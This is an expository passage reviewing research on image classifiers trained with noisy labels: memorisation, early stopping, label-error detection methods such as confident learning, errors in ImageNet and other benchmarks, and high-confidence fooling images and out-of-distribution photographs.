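These proportions come from a network that has learned what similar pictures have in common. Zhang and colleagues had already found that networks eventually fit every label in a partly corrupted set, including the wrong ones. The change from the first stage to the second results from how the pushes of individual labels add up.

Suppose a network with only two classes, "dog" and "cat", is trained on 100 similar photographs of dogs, 80 labelled "dog" and 20 labelled "cat". While the network gives all 100 pictures the same probability p of being a dog, the right labels push the dog score up with a total strength of 80(1 − p), and the wrong labels push it down with a total strength of 20p. At p = 0.5 these strengths are 40 and 10, so training raises p for all 100 pictures, including the 20 labelled "cat". The two strengths balance at p = 0.8, where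 both are 16.

By then, each right label pushes with a strength of 0.2 and each wrong one with 0.8. Features that all the dogs share can't lower the loss any further. But the pictures also differ in details, perhaps a leash or a patch of grass, and a change that uses one of these details affects few other pictures. Little therefore counteracts the push from a mislabelled picture, which is four times as strong as the push from a correctly labelled one. So the network now learns to answer "cat" for the 20 mislabelled pictures, one by one.

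Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, observed this order in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and found that accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network fitted the training labels well, and then fell. They also counted how many held-out pictures would get a different answer after a change too small for a person to see. This number rose sharply as the network began to fit the random labels, which suggests that it was drawing a more complicated boundary between the classes to accommodate them.

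In another test, they trained a network on real data for one epoch (one pass through the training set) and repeated this from 100 random starting points. The network classified many pictures correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the pictures with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If a network stored its examples one at a time, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the result on real data is evidence that the network uses patterns shared between examples.

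Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that both phases occur even in a linear classifier. Their data form two clouds of points, centred on v and −v, and each label has a probability Δ of being replaced by a random one. With two classes, half of the replacements are right by chance, so the right labels are always in the majority. The gradient for class c is

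(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th input, and pᵢ and yᵢ are the predicted probability and the label entry for that class. At the start, the terms in brackets have similar sizes, so the sum points roughly along the line between the two clouds, which is the direction that separates the classes. As the classifier learns this direction, the terms for right labels shrink and those for wrong labels grow. The gradient then turns towards other directions, and if there are enough of them, the classifier eventually fits every wrong label. The proof assumes compact clouds and nearly as many input values as training examples. It does not cover deep networks, although Liu and colleagues show that wrong labels enter the gradient of a deep network through the same term.

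In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) computed each training picture's gradient in the last layer of deep networks and estimated how many directions the gradients spread over. The number rose while the networks were memorising wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. It peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted. This fits the account above, in which exceptions pull in separate directions, but the measurement covers only the last layer.

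### How complete the memorisation is

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed both phases on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. At each noise rate, they trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units ten times, for 200 epochs each time. Every wrong label was a random digit other than the right one, so the noise rates in the table are the true shares of wrong labels.

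| Noise rate | Mislabelled images given their true class at epoch 5 | Wrong labels memorised at epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels it was training on. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. The network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by about epoch 10 to 12, and half of them by epoch 18 to 23. By the end of training, its predictions matched almost all of them.

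The final test accuracies are close to the shares of correct labels (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%). A program that gave each new digit the label of one similar training image would score about the same. In these runs the memorised errors clearly spread to new images, whereas on the more hopeful view they would form narrow spikes that do little harm elsewhere.

None of the runs with wrong labels reached full interpolation, which Baygorrea and Gomes define as 99.9% accuracy on the training labels. The cause was the optimiser, Adam with a constant step size. When they used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead, all the runs with wrong labels interpolated, typically after 113 to 122 epochs. MNIST is an easy dataset and the network was small, but the order of events is similar elsewhere. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), a network trained on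 CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise first fitted the clean labels and had memorised almost all of the wrong ones by epoch 50.

Networks do not always fit the right labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some of the answers in the training set replaced by wrong ones. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. The same happened on MNIST. Liu and Lu used the whole training set in every step instead of a small batch, and they suggest that a wrong label can then give a stronger signal per example than a right one. The early phase in which a network fits mostly the right labels therefore depends partly on how it is trained.

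Liu and Lu also found that a network can memorise the errors and still keep the rule. They treated each hidden unit's weights as a sum of waves and kept only the strongest frequency, which in theory carries the rule for modular addition. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums. The full network had learned the rule, but the weights that fitted the wrong answers masked it in the output. The filter relies on knowing the form of the solution for modular addition, and nobody knows the equivalent for recognising dogs. A more general method, which tried to separate the units that generalise from those that memorise, recovered much less.

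### Massive noise and realistic noise

The title *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) seems to contradict the falling accuracies in the table. In that paper, networks trained on 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one classified more than 90% of new MNIST digits correctly. If the random labels are uniform over the ten classes, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct and each wrong class gets about 10. The noise rate is then 89%, just below the 90% limit.

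When the right label leads each rival by only one percentage point, it takes about 2,100 pictures of a class for the lead to match a typical random fluctuation in the counts. In the earlier example, with 46% against 6%, two or three pictures are enough. Consistent with this, Rolnick and colleagues found that the training set has to grow with the noise. They also explain the effect of noise as a smaller effective batch size, since the pushes from random labels in a batch partly cancel, so fewer examples contribute to learning.

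They added noisy examples to the clean ones, but in a dataset someone has already collected, the errors have usually replaced right labels. When the number of pictures is fixed, such errors reduce accuracy considerably. Liu and colleagues list results for a ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0% with 20% uniform noise, 74.1% with 60% and 53.8% with 80%. The theorem of Priebe and colleagues concerns ever larger datasets, so it gives little reassurance about a dataset of 50,000 pictures.

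On CIFAR-100, uniform and class-dependent errors led to nearly the same accuracy at 20% noise (58.7% and 59.2%), but at 40% noise accuracy was 48.2% with uniform errors and 42.7% with class-dependent ones. This gap is expected, because when all the errors in a class go to a single wrong label, 40% noise brings that label close to outnumbering the right one. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also tolerate errors biased towards easily confused classes, but this can hold only while the right label remains the most common.

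Labels from real sources are a harder test. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of those labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a test accuracy of 69.1% for ordinary training, while the best method in their comparison reached 74.8%. Ordinary training therefore fell at least 5.7 percentage points short of what was possible with the same data.

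### Human errors on CIFAR

Nobody knows the right label of every training picture in Clothing1M. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) avoids this problem by having people relabel the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose original labels serve as the reference. The resulting datasets are called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

Three annotators labeled each CIFAR-10 picture, and choosing among their labels in different ways gives training sets with different noise rates. A single annotator's labels are wrong for about 17% of the pictures. A majority vote lowers this to about 9%, and choosing a wrong label wherever any annotator gave one raises it to about 40%. CIFAR-100N has one new label per picture, and about 40% of these labels are wrong.

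A statistical test in the same work showed that the human errors depend on the individual picture as well as on its class. Networks also memorised the human errors more readily than synthetic errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. A likely reason is that people mislabel pictures that resemble another class. Learning the label "cat" for a dog that looks like a cat requires a smaller change to the network than learning it for an obvious dog. If many annotators make the same mistake on similar pictures, their labels change the network in the same direction, and part of the error becomes a pattern that the network can learn early.

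Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit. After one epoch, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled images their wrong label. Almost all of these errors came from a general tendency to answer with the next digit, whether or not the image was mislabelled.

Classifiers still memorise individual exceptions when the errors are human. Bathula and Joshi found the same rise and fall in the spread of gradients on CIFAR-10N. At the peak, about 94 of the 100 pictures that contributed most to the spread had wrong labels. So the two-phase account applies to human labels too, but the boundary between pattern and exception is less clear than with uniform noise.

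### Why a network may need to memorise

It would be natural to conclude that networks should never memorise exceptions. Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that this would sometimes make them less accurate. His definition compares a network trained with an example to one trained without it:

memorisation of example i = P(label i is predicted after training with i) − P(label i is predicted after training without i)

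The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. If networks label a photograph of a hairless dog "dog" 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 5% of the time when it is not, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.90. An ordinary photograph of a Labrador scores close to zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other Labradors in the training set.

The argument depends on the long tail of real image collections, in which a few kinds of picture are common and many are rare. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds each make up one in 50,000 of all photographs, and the training set has 50,000 pictures. On average, about 368 of these kinds appear exactly once in the training set, and together they account for 0.74% of new photographs. A network that fits the single example of each kind may recognise the next one. A network that treats all these examples as noise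 can lose up to 0.74 percentage points of accuracy, and more if the tail is longer.

Many other pictures that appear only once belong to kinds so rare that no similar picture will ever turn up in a test. Memorising those is useless, but the training set does not show which they are. Wrong labels cause the same problem. A cat labelled "dog" contradicts the pattern learned from other pictures, just as the hairless dog does. Both have a high loss early in training and a low one at the end, and both can have a memorisation score of 0.90. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable at training time. The useful example differs only in that more pictures like it exist, which a single example cannot establish. A person can easily tell the two photographs apart by using knowledge from outside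 the training set.

To test how much rare examples matter, Becker and colleagues applied their penalty on memorisation to ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few pictures. The network could no longer predict those classes correctly. The same penalty had raised accuracy when false labels were added, so whether memorisation helps depends on how many of the exceptions are rare but correctly labelled and how many are errors. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) makes the same qualification about high noise rates, and adds that it is unclear how far the theory, proved under special assumptions, applies to typical datasets.

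### Stopping early

If a network learns the pattern before the exceptions, one remedy is early stopping, which means ending training in between. In the MNIST experiment with 40% noise, this would have kept accuracy at 96.5% instead of letting it fall to 65.9%. The best time to stop was after 3 to 6 epochs with noisy labels, but after 109 on average with clean labels, so someone who doesn't know the noise rate can't rely on a fixed number of epochs.

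The training loss is no guide either, because it keeps falling while the network memorises. The usual solution is to set aside some pictures for validation and keep the version of the network that does best on them. Perhaps surprisingly, the validation labels can be as noisy as the training labels. If the network's true accuracy is a and the errors are uniform over ten classes, its expected agreement with the noisy validation labels is

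a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ/9

At a noise rate of 40%, a network with a true accuracy of 96.5% agrees with about 58% of the noisy labels, and one with 65.9% agrees with about 41%, so the better network still scores higher. But the difference shrinks as noise increases. Each point of true accuracy adds 0.56 points of agreement at 40% noise and only 0.11 at 80%, so more validation pictures are needed to tell which network is better.

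Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules by how many points of test accuracy each lost relative to the best epoch. One of them, Label Wave, needs no validation pictures. It counts how many training pictures get a different predicted class from one epoch to the next, and stops training when this number reaches its first low point.

| Stopping rule | Loss at 20% noise | Loss at 40% | Loss at 60% | Loss at 80% |
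|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| When the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 5,000 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best accuracy on 500 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, best setting | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

These results come from a small network trained on MNIST with uniform noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, validation on 1,000 noisy labels lost 2.0 points on average and Label Wave lost 1.7 when the errors were concentrated on one rival class.

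Even a perfectly timed stop gives up whatever the network would still have learned from the right labels. Liu and colleagues' method, early-learning regularisation, lets training continue but adds a term to the loss for each picture:

λ log(1 − Σ_c p_c t_c)

Here p_c is the network's current probability for class c, t_c is a running average of its earlier probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term falls as the network's current output agrees more closely with its earlier outputs. For a mislabelled dog that the network initially recognised, the term counteracts the push of the wrong label. For correctly labelled dogs, it maintains the push towards the correct label, which would otherwise fade. On CIFAR-10, adding the term raised the accuracy of the ResNet-34 from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% uniform noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% noise.

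Both remedies rely on the network's early answers being better than the labels. They are worse for the hairless dog, because early in training the network has learned only what most dogs look like. Early stopping ends training before the network learns that picture, and the added term may keep the network at its first, wrong answer. Neither remedy helps with blurred dogs that most annotators call cats. The network learns that error as part of the pattern, and the error counts as correct when the validation labels come from the same annotators.

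## Can wrong labels be found with the help of the network that learned them?

Early stopping and early-learning regularisation limit the harm from wrong labels but don't identify which labels are wrong, so they aren't enough for correcting a dataset. Training a network can help find the wrong labels in two ways. Networks usually fit wrong labels later than right ones, so the loss on a wrong label stays high for longer. A network that has never trained on a picture is also more likely to predict a class other than the picture's label if that label is wrong.

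After training, the network's output no longer contains most of the clues about which labels are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a network on the noisiest set of human labels in CIFAR-10N and checked 5,000 of the training pictures, 39.4% of which had wrong labels. After two epochs, the network disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, and its loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.98. After 40 epochs, it disagreed with only 0.6% of the labels, and the AUROC had fallen to 0.76. So anyone who wants to find the wrong labels has to save the losses early in training or train additional networks, and then run a separate procedure that compares the results with the labels.

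### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses held-out predictions to look for wrong labels. The training set is split into four parts, and four networks are each trained on three of them. Each network then predicts labels for the part it was not trained on, so the probabilities for every picture come from a network that could not have memorised its label.

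Next, the procedure sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" over the pictures labelled "dog". A picture counts as a likely dog if its probability of "dog" reaches that threshold, whatever its label. If a picture reaches the thresholds of several classes, it is counted under the most probable one. The procedure leaves pictures that reach no threshold out of the count.

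For example, suppose a dataset has ten pictures, five labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog".

| Label | Held-out probability of that label for each picture | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.55 |

The last "cat" has a probability of 0.70 of being a dog, which is above 0.55, so it is probably a mislabelled dog. The last "dog" has a probability of 0.90 of being a cat, which is above 0.80, so it is probably a mislabelled cat. The fourth "dog" is less clear. At 0.40 for "dog" and 0.60 for "cat", it reaches neither threshold. A simpler rule that flagged every disagreement between label and prediction would have flagged it too, although the networks are generally less sure about dogs. The counts form a table of given labels against likely ones:

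| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 | 1 |

To estimate the noise rate, the procedure scales each row up so that it sums to the number of pictures with that label. The 1 and 3 in the second row become 1.25 and 3.75, which brings the estimate to 2.25 wrong labels out of ten. The procedure can then remove either the two suspects or, in each class, the estimated number of pictures with the lowest probabilities. A new network trains on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many pictures. Alternatively, a person can check the suspects and correct any wrong labels.

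Northcutt and his co-authors tested this procedure on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise. At a noise rate of 20%, it found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Training on the remaining pictures gave a test accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 78.4% for ordinary training. At 40% noise the accuracies were 86.7% and 60.2%, but at 70% they were only 32.4% and 27.0%.

A third of the suspects at 20% noise thus had correct labels. Losing an ordinary Labrador does little harm because the training set has many others, but losing the hairless dog would matter more. Networks that have not trained on it rarely predict its label, so the procedure is likely to flag it as mislabelled.

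The procedure also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and it works less well when many images in a class get the same wrong label. Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to one similar class. Confident learning then separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.69, and 44% of the labels it flagged were correct. With 20% uniform noise, its AUROC was 0.99. The networks that checked the held-out images had trained on the same kind of error, so they often repeated it.

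### Selecting and relabelling during training

Other methods look for wrong labels while the network is still learning. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks with different starting weights. In each batch, each network picks the pictures on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains on those. The share of pictures to drop depends on an estimate of the noise rate. If a single network chose its own pictures, it would keep choosing a mislabeled one once it had begun to fit the wrong label. A second network makes partly different mistakes, so it may still have a high loss on that picture and leave it out. This protection weakens as the two networks become more alike, and does not help with errors that both learn early.

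In the comparison by Northcutt and colleagues, co-teaching was only slightly more accurate than ordinary training, at 81.2% against 78.4% with 20% noise and 62.9% against 60.2% with 40%. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, list results for CIFAR-10N, some from their own reruns. In these results, co-teaching beat ordinary training on one set of single-annotator labels (87.8% against 83.8%) but did worse on the noisiest labels (62.3% against 67.7%). One possible reason is that human errors are easier to fit than random ones, so images with wrong labels can have a low loss from the start.

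DivideMix, a method from 2020, also trains two networks but keeps all the pictures. It fits two bell curves to the losses, one for right labels and one for wrong ones, and uses them to calculate the probability w that a label is right. If w is low, it discards the label and treats the picture as unlabelled, with the networks' average prediction as the new target. Otherwise it mixes the two:

target = w × given label + (1 − w) × prediction

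If w is 0.7 for a picture labelled "dog" and the prediction is 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog, the target is 0.73 dog and 0.27 cat.

This works very well with uniform noise. Fan and Li list DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95.7% at 20% noise and 92.9% at 80%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 74.2% with 50% uniform noise, but only 52.3% with 40% noise when all the mislabeled images of a class got the same wrong label. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N it reached 55.2%, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training.

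A network that learned from wrong labels may repeat those errors when it is used to correct them. Fan and Li examined the CIFAR-100N pictures whose labels were most likely to be right, judging by the loss. The network's proposed targets matched the given labels for 99.7% of these pictures, but matched the true class for only 74.7%. So the proposed target was wrong for about a quarter of the pictures, and in those cases the given label was usually wrong too.

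Fan and Li also measured where in the network this happens, using CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform label noise. They compared each mislabelled picture's internal features with the average features of its true class and of its labelled class. The share of mislabelled pictures closer to the wrong class rose from 29.0% in the first block of layers to 99.7% in the last. The prediction comes from the last layers, so it mostly repeats the wrong label.

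In the DivideMix formula, less trust in the label automatically means more weight for the prediction. If trust in the label is 0.2, the prediction gets 0.8. TRACE tries to avoid this by judging the label and the prediction separately. It multiplies the 0.8 by a score for the prediction, say 0.5, so the label gets 0.2, the prediction gets 0.4, and the picture counts for less in training. In TRACE, trust in the label also depends on whether the two networks agree and whether the picture keeps similar neighbours from the early layers to the late ones.

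Fan and Li added TRACE to four existing methods, with average gains of 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. DivideMix, for instance, rose from 55.2% to 56.0% on CIFAR-100N. The score for the prediction is based on the network's own confidence, so it can stop an uncertain correction but not a confident wrong one.

### Finding errors that the network has already fitted

Li and colleagues asked whether someone with only the trained network and its training set can find the wrong labels. Their label-swap audit uses the gradient that each picture and its label produce. In each layer, the gradient combines the layer's response to the picture with an error signal that depends on the label. Fitting a label makes the gradient small but largely preserves its pattern across the weights. For a cat labelled "dog", the pattern combines responses to a cat with the error signal for "dog", so it does not match either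 class well.

The audit scales every gradient to the same size, ignores the signs, and averages the resulting patterns within each class. It then relabels each picture as the other class with the closest average and recomputes the picture's pattern. The audit flags the picture if the pattern fits the new label better than it fitted the old one. On the network whose predictions differed from only 0.6% of its labels, this score had an AUROC of 0.965, about the same as confident learning (0.967), which needed four more networks.

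The table compares the two methods on 5,000 training pictures from each dataset. Food-101N consists of web photographs of 101 dishes, labelled by search query and checked by people.

| Training labels | Actually wrong | Flagged by label swap | Share of those flags correct | Flagged by confident learning | Share of those flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform noise | 20.3% | 19.4% | 99% | 20.5% | 96% |
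| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 39.4% | 28.9% | 97% | 34.3% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 19.2% | 96% | 34.7% | 84% |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 13.1% | 74% | 19.8% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | assumed 0% | 1.0% | – | 4.6% | – |

Both methods find nearly all the wrong labels when the noise is uniform, but the audit misses many of the errors in human labels. On CIFAR-100N it flagged only 45% of the wrong labels, although few of its flags were false alarms. On Food-101N, people had confirmed more than half of the labels that confident learning flagged. Confident learning still estimated the noise rate almost exactly, because its false alarms happened to balance the errors it missed.

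Retraining without the flagged pictures raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average. On the clean datasets with their original labels, the same procedure changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points, so deleting some correctly labelled pictures does little harm on average. Accuracy on rare kinds of picture could still have fallen, because they make up only a small part of the test set. These results come from a preliminary version of the paper, in which Li and colleagues test their own method. They used networks already trained on ImageNet, which may have helped the networks keep distinguishing cats from dogs while training on noisy labels.

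### Label errors in ten test sets

Many of these experiments use noise rates of 20% or more, while established benchmarks have far fewer errors. When errors are rarer, a flag is less reliable even if the method is equally good. Suppose a method flags 90% of wrong labels and 2% of right ones. If 40% of the labels are wrong, 97% of its flags are correct, but if only 0.5% are wrong, that falls to 18%. The remaining 82% are correctly labelled pictures that are difficult for the network to classify.

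Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to six image datasets, three text datasets and one audio dataset. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each flagged example, choosing the given label, the label the network preferred, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone, so examples for which most workers chose both labels also counted, including 597 ImageNet pictures. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors.

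| Dataset | Pictures | Suspects | Confirmed errors | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |

As expected, most of the suspect images in the cleanest datasets had correct labels. The false alarms included a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled as an airplane, and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

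The figure for CIFAR-100 also affects how to read the last row of the previous table. That row treats every original label as right. If the training labels contain about as many errors as the test labels, some of the 4.6% that confident learning flagged were probably real errors.

For ImageNet, experts also examined one random unflagged picture from each class, spending over a minute on each, compared with about five seconds for the workers. They found a problem with 16% of these pictures, which would bring the total for ImageNet to nearly 20%. The organisers of ImageNet had found errors in only 0.3% of pictures, but they did not count it as an error when the given label and another label were both right. This was the case for more than half of the unflagged pictures in which the experts found a problem.

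Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet networks, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 pictures for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On these pictures, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the annotators' systematic errors more closely. They calculate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if such pictures made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

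The selection of these pictures may explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the suspected errors and generated the new labels, so the set contains only errors for which the workers preferred that network's label. This favours networks with similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

### How ImageNet got its labels

Many of ImageNet's problems come from asking annotators to vote on a single proposed label for each picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that this label came from the search query, and that the annotators did not see the other classes. An annotator who does not know that ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier may well accept the wrong one.

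Tsipras and colleagues measured the effect by asking new annotators the original question about 10,000 validation pictures, for other plausible labels as well as the official one. For nearly 40% of the pictures, the annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the options together and had to choose. Much of the confusion therefore came from the form of the question, so the original annotators could not have corrected many of the search engines' mistakes.

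More than a fifth of the pictures showed objects from several classes. In 650 of these 2,156 pictures, most annotators thought the official label did not describe the main object. Networks still predicted the official label more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, they predicted "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, where people saw mainly a military uniform. A network can therefore gain accuracy by learning which of two visible objects ImageNet's labels tend to describe, though this skill has little use elsewhere.

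In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation set with a more careful procedure. Recent networks had made substantially less progress when measured with these labels than with the original ones. Some networks also predicted the new labels better than the original labels did.

### What counts as a mistake

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every apparent mistake that one large network made on 20,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Experts had earlier listed several acceptable labels for these pictures where necessary, and 676 of the network's answers did not match the lists. Five reviewers compared each new kind of answer with other pictures of the class, searched the web when needed, and discussed the cases they disagreed on. In one case, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow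 car without a taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the network was right.

The reviewers removed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, or 44%, because the network's answer was right, the case was unclear, or the reference label was faulty. They rated 41% of the remaining 378 as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. Mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle counted as major, and confusing two breeds of large white dog as minor. When they reviewed 198 new answers from a second network, they found that 92 were also right or had been judged against a faulty reference label.

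The same network thus has several error rates. It was wrong on 10.5% of the full validation set according to the original single labels. It was wrong on 3.7% of the reviewed pictures according to the earlier lists, 2.1% according to the corrected lists, and about 0.9% if minor mistakes are not counted. The lower figures depend on people's judgement. The reviewers were not experts on dog breeds, and they could see the network's answer and its probability while they decided, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

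Duplicate pictures show how arbitrary a single label can be. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation pictures also appear in the training set, each under a different label. A network that memorises the training label is therefore marked wrong on the same picture in the validation set. Among the duplicates whose acceptable labels were known, 66% had a training label that was also acceptable.

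When a network and a label disagree, the network may therefore be wrong, the label may be wrong, both may be right, or the class may be defined too loosely to decide. A person has to look at the picture to find out which. The review covered only such disagreements, so it would have missed any picture that the annotators and the network had mislabeled in the same way.

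## What does a classifier say about an image that belongs to none of its classes?

When an image belongs to none of a classifier's classes, the classifier should ideally give a low-confidence answer, so that a person or another program can reject it. Confidence is often lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but researchers have also found noise, abstract patterns and ordinary photographs on which confidence is as high as on a clear picture of a dog.

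### Images evolved to get high confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that people could not recognise but that a network would assign to a class with near certainty. They used two trained networks, LeNet and AlexNet, and left their weights unchanged. LeNet misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits, and AlexNet's top prediction was wrong on 42.6% of ImageNet pictures.

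They searched with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm stores the image that has received the highest probability for that class so far. At each step, it picks a stored image at random, makes small random changes to it and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image.

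The experimenters encoded the images in two ways. In the first, the algorithm started from random noise and changed individual pixel values, so the images looked like television static. In the second, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. The second encoding had also produced recognisable objects on a website where people chose which images to breed, and AlexNet's top prediction for these images was often related to the names people had given them.

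| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

None of the images produced for the digit classes looked like digits. Static worked much less well on ImageNet, although the search still found static images that the classifier labeled with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. For patterns, the median confidence was 88.11%, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

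The patterns were least successful at fooling the network in the dog and cat classes, of which ImageNet has many. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may be harder to fool there because it has trained on more pictures of these animals. Softmax may also contribute. An image gets a high probability for "Japanese spaniel" only if it scores high for that breed and low for the similar Blenheim spaniel, and a random search has difficulty finding such an image.

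A search produced these images by maximizing the network's own confidence, so the experiment shows that such images exist but does not measure how often a user would submit one. Static that AlexNet classifies with high confidence seems to be rare, since 20,000 generations of searching ended at a confidence of 22% or less for about half of the classes. Some patterns evolved on one network also got 99.99% confidence from another with a different design, so they did not depend on a single set of weights.

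Newer designs have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (2025) repeated both searches on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and added a simpler search that changes very few pixels and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence. Confidence often came close to certainty in both types of network. Adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class did not protect the digit networks, because a new search found more images that fooled them.

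### Photographs of objects outside the list

A user is more likely to submit a photograph of something missing from the classifier's list of classes than to submit an evolved pattern. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 such photographs in the ImageNet-O dataset. They started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way as the 1,000-class set, and deleted the pictures of those 1,000 classes. From the rest, they kept pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, then selected clear ones by hand. For example, ImageNet-O includes pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex, which is not one of the 1,000 classes, although triceratops is.

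Nobody altered these photographs, but they were selected because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. The results from other networks are therefore more informative.

Hendrycks and colleagues mixed the 2,000 ImageNet-O photographs with ordinary validation pictures and ranked them by confidence, lowest first. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). This is roughly the average share of flagged pictures that belong to none of the classes, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while guessing scores 16.67% because one picture in six came from ImageNet-O.

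A newly trained ResNet-50 got 16.2%, the deeper ResNet-152 got 18.0%, and the vision transformer DeiT-base got 24.8%. Even a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains some of the same pictures, reached only 21.86%. Pictures chosen to fool one network thus fooled the others almost as well, and the networks' confidence was nearly useless for finding them.

### Networks of 2025 and 2026

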